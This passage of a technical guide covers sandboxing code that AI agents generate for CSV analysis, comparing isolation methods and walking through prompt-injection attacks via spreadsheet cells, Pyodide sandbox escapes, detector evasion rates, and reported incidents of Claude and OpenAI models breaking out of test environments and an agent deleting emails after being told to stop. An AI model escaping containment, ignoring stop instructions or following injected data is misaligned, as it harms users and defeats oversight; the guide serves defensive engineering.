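The main difference between the boundaries is how the code reaches the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls files, memory and network connections. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls. For example, when pandas reads `titanic.csv`, Python uses system calls to get the file's contents. Kernels have bugs, and an attacker can sometimes use a system call to trigger one and take over the whole machine. Hostile code is therefore more dangerous if it can call the host's kernel directly.

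According to *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), a Python virtual environment keeps packages separate but does not protect files anywhere else, so it does not count as a boundary for generated code.

#### A separate process with reduced rights

The lightest option is to run the code in a second process and have the kernel block most of its requests. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) does this on Linux without administrator rights. Before the code starts, Sandlock gives the kernel a list of the files and ports the code may use and the system calls it may not make. A supervising process handles requests whose details matter, such as the address of a connection. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and fails closed on older versions.

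Ordinary Python runs in a Sandlock process, and Wang and Zheng could import libraries with compiled components, including pandas. But the code still sends its permitted system calls to the host's kernel. Wang and Zheng do not try to protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM for hostile code on a system shared by many customers. Sandlock therefore suits an analyst's laptop better than a public website.

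#### Containers

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the kernel features that a Linux container combines. Namespaces give the code its own view of processes and the network, control groups limit its memory and processor use, and a filter blocks some system calls. A container also has its own files, so developers can install almost any Linux library in it.

The code still calls the host's kernel directly. A stricter system call filter would leave an attacker fewer calls to try, but ordinary programs need many of them. Agache and colleagues cite research finding that a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needed 224.

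#### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, places a second kernel between the code and the host's kernel. This second kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program without the host kernel's privileges. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry handles every system call itself and never passes one straight through to the host. It can make only a small set of host calls of its own, so an attacker who took control of the Sentry would still need another flaw to take over the machine.

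gVisor works with Docker and does not need hardware support for virtual machines, as gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* explains. Most Linux software runs on it, but the Sentry leaves out some specialised functions. gVisor's *Production guide* lists data pipelines among the workloads with little or no slowdown, whereas databases and other programs that constantly read and write run more slowly. Calculations run directly on the processor, and only system calls take the longer route.

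#### MicroVMs

A virtual machine gives the code its own kernel, running on simulated hardware. A microVM is a virtual machine that omits nearly everything a short program does not need. Amazon built Firecracker to create microVMs for services such as Lambda, where many customers' programs share the same servers.

Hostile code that takes over the kernel inside a microVM controls only that microVM. To reach the host, it also has to break the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the hardware. Firecracker, Amazon's monitor, has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, an older alternative. Amazon also limits the monitor to 24 different system calls. Agache and colleagues found no software that failed to run in a microVM, apart from programs that need particular hardware.

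gVisor's developers warn against assuming that a virtual machine is always safer, because its security depends on how much of the host it exposes. Either option is a large improvement on an ordinary container, where a single kernel flaw can be enough.

#### Python in WebAssembly

Pyodide, which Flowise used for its CSV Agent, runs Python inside a JavaScript program. WebAssembly confines Python to its own memory, but the JavaScript program determines what else the code can reach. Running Pyodide in a visitor's browser keeps the code off the server, but Pyodide has often failed to isolate code when run on a server.

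In *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, Tokarev and Pearl (2026) tested seven products that used Pyodide and escaped its restrictions in all seven. The products blocked selected Python modules, but code could do the same things through lower-level functions. What escaped code can do depends on the program that runs the JavaScript. Node.js, the usual choice on servers, normally lets escaped code do whatever the application can. Deno requires explicit permission to use files, the network or other programs. The optional WebAssembly executor in smolagents gave Deno permission to start other programs, and Hugging Face removed the executor in May 2026.

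One of the seven products was Grist, a spreadsheet program with Python formulas. MITRE's *pyodide sandbox option is insecure* (2026) states that Pyodide on Node.js "does not have a useful sandbox barrier", so a malicious spreadsheet could run programs on the server. The flaw scored 9.1. Grist switched to Deno in version 1.7.9, and users of older versions could select gVisor instead. Cohere's Terrarium, another of the seven, was a sandbox for work such as data analysis. Cohere archived it without fixing a flaw that scored 9.3.

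Pyodide also limits which libraries the code can use. For example, panel-live, a tool for running Python dashboards in web pages, supports pandas, NumPy, scikit-learn and more than 200 other packages through Pyodide, but not PyTorch or TensorFlow. Memory is limited to 2 GB, which a large table can exceed.

#### Hosted sandboxes

With a hosted sandbox, another company runs the code on its own servers and returns the result. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, reports that the hosted sandbox E2B uses Firecracker microVMs. An attacker who escapes from a hosted sandbox reaches the provider's machine, not the developer's. However, the developer has to send the table outside the company. The model provider already receives the question and often the first few rows, but if the developer uses that provider's code interpreter, it receives the whole table.

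#### The boundaries compared

The start-up times in this table are for sandboxes that run almost nothing. Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock and list approximate times for Docker and gVisor, and the Firecracker figures come from Agache and colleagues. "Unknown" marks entries that were not confirmed from primary documentation.

| Boundary | What separates the code from the host | What they still share | Python libraries | Start-up time |
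|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process with reduced rights (Sandlock) | Access rules in the host's kernel | Kernel and hardware | Those installed on the host | About 6 ms |
| Container (Docker) | Namespaces and a system-call filter | Kernel and hardware | Almost any for Linux | About 300 ms |
| gVisor | A second kernel with few rights | Hardware; host kernel indirectly | Most for Linux | About 200 ms |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Its own kernel and a confined monitor | Hardware; host kernel indirectly | Almost any for Linux | 125–150 ms |
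| Pyodide on a server | Restrictions in Python and the JavaScript program's permissions | The JavaScript process | pandas and over 200 others; no PyTorch | A few seconds in `langchain-sandbox` |
| Hosted sandbox | Firecracker at E2B; unknown at Daytona | The provider's hardware | Depends on the service | Unknown |

### Start-up time with pandas

A data-analysis agent usually spends more time loading libraries than starting its sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in gVisor sandboxes, where importing pandas, PyTorch or NLTK (a language-processing library) from disk took between 2.7 and 7.3 seconds. Much of that time went into compiling Python files, and compiling them in advance reduced import times to between 1.0 and 2.8 seconds.

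A snapshot is faster still. The developer starts a sandbox, imports the libraries and saves the contents of its memory, and every later sandbox starts from that saved copy. In seconds, the start-up time was approximately

0.32 + 0.0031 × snapshot size in megabytes + import time of any missing packages

A 32-megabyte snapshot with NumPy, pandas, scikit-learn and Matplotlib would therefore be ready in about 0.42 seconds. Importing seaborn, a charting library that is not in the snapshot, adds about 0.3 seconds.

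Readie keeps a set of such snapshots and chooses the fastest one for each request. Sivaraman and colleagues tested it on 257 tasks from InfiAgent, a benchmark of questions about CSV files. The total running time was about one thirteenth of that in the benchmark's own environment, where most of the time had gone into starting up because the code for these questions is short. Readie was slower with code unlike the examples used to plan its snapshots, and 5 per cent of those requests took more than seven seconds to start.

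The longest delay in these measurements occurred when the image was not yet on the server. The sandbox took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. A developer can avoid this download by keeping the image on every machine that runs generated code.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues doubted that conventional server-side sandboxes would suit these applications, because the sandboxes tend to be large and strict limits might break useful functions. Size is now a weak objection, since Firecracker adds less than 5 MB of memory per microVM. Strict limits can still break useful functions, however. For example, an agent that downloads exchange rates to answer a question will not work without a network connection.

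### What to put inside the sandbox

Isolation does not protect anything that the developer puts inside it, such as the working directory that CrewAI's container could access.

The sandbox needs a copy of one table, preferably limited to the rows and columns the user is allowed to see. Readie's sandboxes share no files with the host, and the application passes the data in as a variable. Working on a copy also protects the original from accidental changes.

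Credentials should stay in the application. The application needs the model provider's key to request the code, but the sandbox can run the code without it. A new process normally inherits the environment variables of the program that started it, so a developer who uses a separate process as the sandbox has to clear them first.

The sandbox should have no outbound network connection. A list of permitted addresses is weaker protection, because an attacker may control an account or page at a permitted address, as Wang and Zheng point out. Blocking the network also prevents generated code from installing packages. Sivaraman and colleagues found that 30.8 per cent of the agent sessions they studied imported new packages after the first round of code, so the developer should install a broad set in advance.

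Developers also need to check that the block works. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions stated the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

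These models had been told to attack a target and ran without their usual safeguards, so the cases are poor evidence of how often a data-analysis agent would misuse a connection. They are more useful for showing how long a misconfiguration can go unnoticed. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts the search had missed. Trying to connect from inside the sandbox would have revealed the problem immediately.

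#### Limits and reuse

Without limits on memory and processor use, one request can slow the service for everyone. gVisor leaves these limits to the host's control groups. Sandlock instead counts the memory a program requests. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for buggy code but weaker than control groups against a deliberate attack. The application should enforce a time limit from outside the sandbox, by destroying it when time runs out, because hostile code can disable a timer in its own process.

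Each user needs a fresh sandbox. It can stay open while that user asks further questions, so that the application does not have to reload the table, but nobody else should use it afterwards. The application should choose the session identifier, since a user who could supply one might enter another user's sandbox.

Lambda's strong isolation between functions may not separate one user from another. Amazon never shares a microVM between two functions, but it reuses the same microVM and process for many requests to one function. Agache and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that keeps its value from one request to the next. If a developer built a public CSV service as a single function, one visitor's code could stay in memory and read the next visitor's table.

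Keeping a few sandboxes ready lets code run without waiting for a new one to start. The average number needed is the rate at which the service uses them multiplied by the time each takes to start. If a microVM takes 125 milliseconds to start, a service that uses eight per second needs an average of one in reserve.

### A hostile request to a public CSV service

Suppose a website lets anyone upload a CSV file and ask questions about it. The web application stores the uploads, holds the model provider's API key and sends requests to the model. A second server, the worker, starts a fresh microVM for each visitor and copies in that visitor's file. Generated code runs in the microVM for up to 30 seconds, with one processor core, 512 MB of memory and no network access.

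An attacker uploads an ordinary file and asks for code that collects the server's keys and other visitors' files and sends them to an outside address. In the web application, the attacker can reach only the upload form and the question box. The application treats the question as text and never runs the code itself.

The application adds the question to its prompt and calls the model. The attacker may then completely control the generated code. They may also get the model to repeat the rest of the prompt, so the prompt must not contain passwords or other customers' data. The application sends the model's API key to the provider separately, not in the prompt. The attack would end here if the model refused the request, but the design does not depend on a refusal.

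Inside the microVM, the code can access Python, the installed packages and the attacker's own file. The environment variables contain no keys, there are no other uploads to read, and the connection to the outside address fails. If the code tries to use all the memory or run forever, the worker destroys the microVM. The attacker gains some free computing time, which the service can limit by restricting each visitor's number of requests.

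A more capable attacker might try to escape the microVM. A flaw in the microVM's kernel would give them control of it, but it still contains only one file. To escape, they would also need a flaw in Firecracker's monitor and another to get past the restrictions on the monitor. If the code ran in an ordinary container instead, one flaw in the worker's kernel could be enough.

An attacker who reached the worker could read the tables of other visitors whose code was running there. The worker should therefore be a separate machine from the web application, with no database password, no model key and no access to stored uploads. It needs only the files the application sends it, and only while visitors are using them.

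The last layer protects the application from the result the microVM returns. The attacker controls everything in that result, so the application should accept only simple formats, such as text, numbers or an image of limited size. Python's `pickle` format is unsuitable because loading a pickled object can run code, which would give the attacker control of the application.

### Risks that remain

Isolation does not make an answer correct. When Sivaraman and colleagues replayed the same generated code in different sandboxes, the results did not change. If the model misunderstands a column, the average it computes will be just as wrong in a microVM. Someone can also hide an instruction in a cell to change an answer, for example by leaving one supplier's late deliveries out of a count, and the user who asked the question would see an ordinary-looking number.

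Generated code can also reveal any part of the table it receives. This hardly matters when attackers upload their own files, but many services answer questions about a company's data. If the application copies every customer's orders into the sandbox and relies on the prompt to keep them private, a visitor can ask for code that prints them all. The application has to remove the rows a visitor isn't allowed to see before it copies the table into the sandbox.

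If the application inserts the answer into a page as HTML, an attacker can include a script that runs in the reader's browser. An image can also leak data without a script. Suppose an honest user uploads a file with a hidden instruction, and the answer includes an image whose web address contains values from the table. When the user's browser requests the image, it sends those values to the attacker's server, even though the sandbox has no network connection. Displaying answers as plain text prevents both attacks, and the application can still show charts by creating the image files itself.

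Sandboxes also have flaws. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. That environment failed to contain the models as intended, whereas Anthropic's case involved a misconfiguration.

Code can extract another program's secrets without breaking the isolation boundary by measuring effects on hardware they share, such as how long a memory access takes. gVisor relies on the host and its processor to prevent these side-channel attacks. Agache and colleagues recommend several changes to the host's settings, some of which reduce performance. A service with especially sensitive tables can avoid sharing hardware between customers, at a higher cost.

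Developers who run their own sandboxes have to install security updates for the host's kernel and the sandbox software. Amazon does this for Lambda by replacing the whole system image on each server, because it found that updating individual packages makes large groups of servers become inconsistent. A small service with one worker can do the same by rebuilding that machine regularly, which is easy if the worker stores nothing permanently.

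## Designing safer settings and checking an application that uses them

A separate worker protects the application only if the agent library sends generated code to it. The code instead ran in the application's own process when a developer forgot an argument in PandasAI or when the Docker service was stopped in CrewAI. Library authors can prevent most such failures by changing the interface. Developers who depend on an older interface have to check what it does in their own application.

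### Replacing the boolean with an executor

A boolean can determine whether code runs but not where. An executor settles both, because each one runs code in one particular place. The first signature below is a shortened version of LangChain's, and the second is a possible replacement:

```python
# Before
create_pandas_dataframe_agent(llm, df, ..., allow_dangerous_code=False, **kwargs)

# After
create_dataframe_agent(llm, df, *, executor=None)
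```

If the developer passes no executor, the new function builds an agent without a Python tool. The agent can still call a few fixed table operations, such as counting and averaging, so a newcomer's first example works without Docker. The library's maintainers have to write and support those operations, and users will soon ask questions that the operations don't cover. Existing programs would also stop working after the upgrade. Microsoft accepted that disruption when it made Docker the default in AutoGen, because it wanted users to think about the risks before running code locally.

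An analyst with a private notebook may still want to run code on the host, and the library can offer that under a name that describes it:

```python
# Before
create_pandas_dataframe_agent(llm, df, allow_dangerous_code=True)

# After
create_dataframe_agent(llm, df, executor=UnsafeHostExecutor())
```

Google's *Class UnsafeLocalCodeExecutor* documents a component that runs code "without sandboxing or security restrictions". Because the component has "Unsafe" in its name, a reviewer who has never used the library can see that a line using it runs code unsafely. The drawbacks are small, mainly an extra import and a name that some users will find alarming.

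When isolation is missing, the function should fail. AutoGen's helper for choosing an executor does the opposite, in outline:

```python
# Before
try:
    return DockerExecutor()
except Exception:
    return LocalExecutor()

# After
return DockerExecutor()  # raises an error if Docker is unavailable
```

The container executor should also contain no code for running Python anywhere else. Then Python can't run outside the container if Docker stops between the library's check and the run, a case that CrewAI's tool didn't handle safely. The drawback is that the agent can't answer questions that require running code until somebody restarts Docker.

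Passed keyword arguments need a change too. LangChain's CSV function forwards whatever it receives, so the most important setting does not appear in its signature:

```python
# Before (simplified)
def create_csv_agent(llm, path, **kwargs):
    return create_pandas_dataframe_agent(llm, read_csv(path), **kwargs)

# After
def create_csv_agent(llm, path, *, executor=None):
    return create_dataframe_agent(llm, read_csv(path), executor=executor)
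```

With the second version, the developer's editor shows the parameter, and a misspelled or obsolete argument causes an error. Maintainers have to update both functions whenever they add a parameter.

Python cannot stop a wrapper from hard-coding `executor=UnsafeHostExecutor()`, as Langflow hard-coded the flag. The library could therefore let whoever runs the server override the wrapper by setting an environment variable that blocks the host executor. No value of the variable would enable that executor. AutoGen's `AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER` is riskier because it can turn isolation off. The new variable would be another setting to document, and it would help only on servers where someone sets it.

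The host executor should write a log entry each time it runs code. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors.local* issues a warning when a program creates the local executor, so a server could show one warning at startup and then run thousands of pieces of code without another. The log will take up space, and it needs its own access rules because the generated code may contain customers' names from users' questions. The executor should write the entry before the code runs and send it to another machine, because hostile code could delete a local log.

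### Libraries that already require an executor

AutoGen's redesigned version requires developers to supply an executor when they create a `CodeExecutorAgent`. In Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._code_executor_agent*, the constructor is, in short form, `CodeExecutorAgent(name, code_executor, *, description=...)`. Only the description has a default, so Python raises an error if the developer leaves out the executor. AutoGen's `PythonCodeExecutionTool` also requires an executor.

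However, making the executor a required argument does not guarantee isolation, which depends on the executor the developer chooses. For example, a developer can pass in the result of AutoGen's helper function, which may be the local executor if Docker is down.

According to LangChain's *Sandboxes*, the Deep Agents library checks before every model call whether the agent's backend, the component that stores its files, can also run commands. If it can't, the library leaves out the `execute` tool. The default backend can't run commands, so a new agent can't either until the developer chooses one that can.

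The library checks for an interface called `SandboxBackendProtocol`. The name is misleading because the check establishes only that a backend can run commands, not that it isolates them. LangChain's `LocalShellBackend`, for example, provides the same `execute` tool but runs commands directly on the developer's machine. LangChain warns against using it in production or with untrusted input. Another backend has a `root_dir` parameter that appears to limit which files the agent can reach, but by default, with `virtual_mode` off, it "provides no security".

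### Auditing a small CSV chatbot

Suppose an online shop has an internal page where support staff ask questions about `orders.csv`, a nightly export. One column, `comment`, contains whatever customers typed at checkout. The developer built the page with `create_csv_agent`, got the error about `allow_dangerous_code`, and set the flag to `True`. Only staff can open the page, so nobody considers it exposed.

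The audit starts with a text search for execution settings and REPL tools. It should cover the installed packages and any exported flows from visual builders as well as the shop's own code:

```
grep -rnE "allow_dangerous_code|PythonAstREPLTool|PythonREPL|create_(csv|pandas_dataframe)_agent" app/ flows/ .venv/
```

Other libraries require different search terms, such as `allow_code_execution`, `unsafe_mode`, `use_docker`, `LocalCommandLineCodeExecutor` and `LocalShellBackend`. Searching for `exec(` and `eval(` finds more uses but also returns many harmless lines. In the installed packages, most matches will be the library's own definitions, so the developer should look for packages that call them. In this example, the search finds the line in the chatbot and a CSV Agent node in an old Langflow flow that a colleague built for a demonstration.

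The developer then works out who can supply questions or data. Only staff type questions into the internal page, so a direct attack would need a dishonest employee or a stolen login. But any customer can write a comment on an order, and the agent pastes the first rows of the table into its prompt, so an indirect attack needs only an order with a hostile comment.

The developer can find where the code runs by passing the Python tool a harmless expression that returns the process ID and machine name, then comparing them with the web application's. They match, so generated code runs inside the web application's process. That process holds the model provider's key and the password for the orders database, which the export script also uses.

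The next step is to remove the interpreter or isolate it. The developer reads a month of questions and finds that nearly all ask for counts, totals or averages, so a few fixed operations can replace the Python tool. If staff had needed free-form analysis, the developer would have moved the code to a sandbox. The developer also deletes the old flow, uninstalls `langchain-experimental`, and replaces the key and the password because the application kept no record of the code it had run.

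A test can stop the interpreter from coming back unnoticed:

```python
def test_agent_has_only_expected_tools():
    names = {tool.name for tool in build_agent().tools}
    assert names == {"count_rows", "average", "total"}
```

The test compares the complete set of tools, so it fails if anyone adds a tool, even one that a future version of the library has renamed. A test that checked only for `python_repl_ast`, LangChain's current name for its Python tool, would miss a renamed tool. An application that still runs generated code needs different tests. One can place a fake key in the web application's environment and confirm that code in the sandbox cannot read it. Another can stop the sandbox service and confirm that the agent returns an error.

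The developer should also subscribe to security advisories for every agent library and wrapper in use, but the advisories have gaps. OSV lists only the `langflow` package as affected by the CSV Agent flaw, although the vulnerable file is in the `lfx` part of the source code. A scanner might therefore miss a server that has only LFX installed. `langchain-experimental` is no longer maintained, so a new flaw may never get a fix. Repeating the search after each upgrade is safer than waiting for an advisory.

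### When the agent does not need Python

In a fixed operation such as the shop's `count_rows`, the model supplies only the values:

```python
def count_rows(column, comparison, value):
    if column not in COLUMNS or comparison not in {"=", "<", ">"}:
        raise ValueError("not permitted")
    sql = f'SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE "{column}" {comparison} ?'
    return db.execute(sql, [value]).fetchone()[0]
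```

The question mark is a placeholder in a prepared statement, so the database treats the value that fills it only as data. Column names and comparison operators cannot be passed that way, so the function checks them against a list. The DuckDB project, whose analytical database runs inside an application, recommends prepared statements when the developer controls the query, but notes that they give no protection if an outsider can write the query.

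If the model can write SQL, users can ask many more questions. In LangChain's *CSV*, a guide from 2024, the developer loads the Titanic table into an SQLite database. An agent then reads the column names and three sample rows, and writes a query for the survivors' average age. LangChain recommended this method over Python, but the example gives the agent the same database connection the developer used to create the table, so the agent could also change or delete the table. The sample rows also go into the prompt, so text in them could still carry an indirect injection.

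A read-only account prevents changes to the data, and LangChain advises making the permissions as narrow as possible, though this reduces the risk without eliminating it. The account should see only the tables and rows that the user may see. Some databases need more than that. DuckDB's own advice is to treat its SQL "like code in Bash or Python", because a query can read other files and use the network with the application's permissions. If the nightly job saves the orders as a DuckDB file, the chatbot can open it like this:

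```python
db = duckdb.connect("orders.duckdb", read_only=True)
db.execute("SET enable_external_access = false")
db.execute("SET memory_limit = '1GB'")
db.execute("SET lock_configuration = true")
```

The second line blocks access to outside files, and the last stops a later query from changing the settings. Willison (2026) found in *DuckDB Security Constraints for Untrusted Query Execution* that such settings effectively limited queries to approved data. DuckDB describes them as an extra layer that cannot replace a sandbox. Both can be true, because settings that work as documented can still fail if the database has a bug. For staff questions about orders, the settings and a time limit are probably enough. A public page that accepts any SQL should also have a sandbox.

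| What the model writes | A Titanic question it can answer | What it cannot answer | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values for a fixed operation | How many passengers were over 60? | Anything the developer did not anticipate | Wrong answers; disclosure of whatever the operations return |
| SQL on a restricted connection | What was the average age of survivors in each class? | Questions that need a chart, and most statistical modelling | Wrong answers; disclosure of any row the account can read; slow queries; database flaws |
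| Python in a sandbox | Which factors best predicted survival? | Questions that need blocked data or a network connection | Wrong answers; disclosure of the table in the sandbox; sandbox flaws |

Researchers disagree about how much less accurate models are when they write SQL instead of Python. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) tested models on 145 questions about real-world tables, excluding questions that needed charts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.545 when it wrote Python and 0.241 when it wrote SQL, and GPT-4o scored 0.303 and 0.145. The SQL had more syntax errors and more often used the wrong column. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) found that the two languages performed similarly if the model had enough context, and that Python was more sensitive to missing background knowledge.

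The choice of questions may explain the difference. The second study adapted BIRD, a benchmark designed for SQL, so its questions suit SQL. The first study also used models much weaker than current ones, which probably make fewer syntax errors. A developer can find out which works better for one application by trying both on a few dozen real questions from its users.

### Human approval before the code runs

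Some developers keep the interpreter and have a person approve each piece of code. This cannot work on a public page if the visitor is the one who approves it, because attackers would approve their own requests. On the shop's page, a staff member could in principle reject code that came from a customer's comment, but only if they can read Python.

People who work with code also miss most dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

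The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing permission requests with an automated check. But its data on real use is consistent with inattention. Users approved 97 per cent of permission requests, though most were probably safe. About half of active command-line users had created standing rules for shell commands, and these often allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python.

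Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 47.7 per cent believed they read requests carefully, 20.6 per cent approved by default, and 33.6 per cent had become less careful over time. About three quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. With a data-analysis agent, developers can't pick out such requests by type, because every request is to run Python code, whether it counts rows or deletes a file.

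Clearer approval requests would help only partly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned approval off, and in 31 the request did not make the effect clear. For example, approving a command that runs a script authorises whatever the script contains. A data-analysis agent can display the code it generates, but the user still has to work out what the code would do.

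Rules set in advance did not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. One group could set rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on each action individually.

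Approval is more useful for a few actions whose consequences a person can recognise, such as writing a corrected address back to the orders database. Microsoft recommends giving such actions their own tool calls, because generated code that performs several of them gets a single approval for the whole run. The analysis can then run in the sandbox without interrupting anyone. Sandboxing also takes work, because each new capability needs configuring, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out.

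### Prompt instructions and injection detectors

Developers can instruct the model to write only code that reads the table, or to ignore any instructions in the data. Such instructions are easy to add and may prevent some accidents, but nothing enforces them. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop, even though nobody had attacked it. In an attack, the developer's instruction also competes with the attacker's text in the same prompt.

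Injection detectors look for hostile instructions in the model's input, and related classifiers look for harmful actions among those it proposes. Anthropic's auto mode uses both. Trajectory Labs, a company that tested auto mode for Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios with hidden instructions ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. The detectors explain only part of this result, because just 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without them. Automated review reduced the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent.

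Attackers who study a detector do better. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote attacks designed to get past Anthropic's classifier, which still missed 7 per cent of them after improvements. If each attempt had an independent 7 per cent chance, the probability that at least one of ten would succeed is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic warns that the 7 per cent figure does not apply to ordinary traffic. But a chatbot usually lets people try again, and an attacker can change the wording each time.

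The Trajectory Labs tests covered only indirect attacks, in which the user is honest. Auto mode checks whether an action matches what the user wanted, which helps when a customer's comment tells the agent to send the orders elsewhere. If the user is the attacker, the harmful action is what the user asked for, so this check is much less useful on a public page.

Detectors are still worth adding to a sandboxed agent. They can alert the developer to attempted attacks, and they might catch a hidden instruction to leave certain orders out of a total. A sandbox would run the altered calculation like any other.
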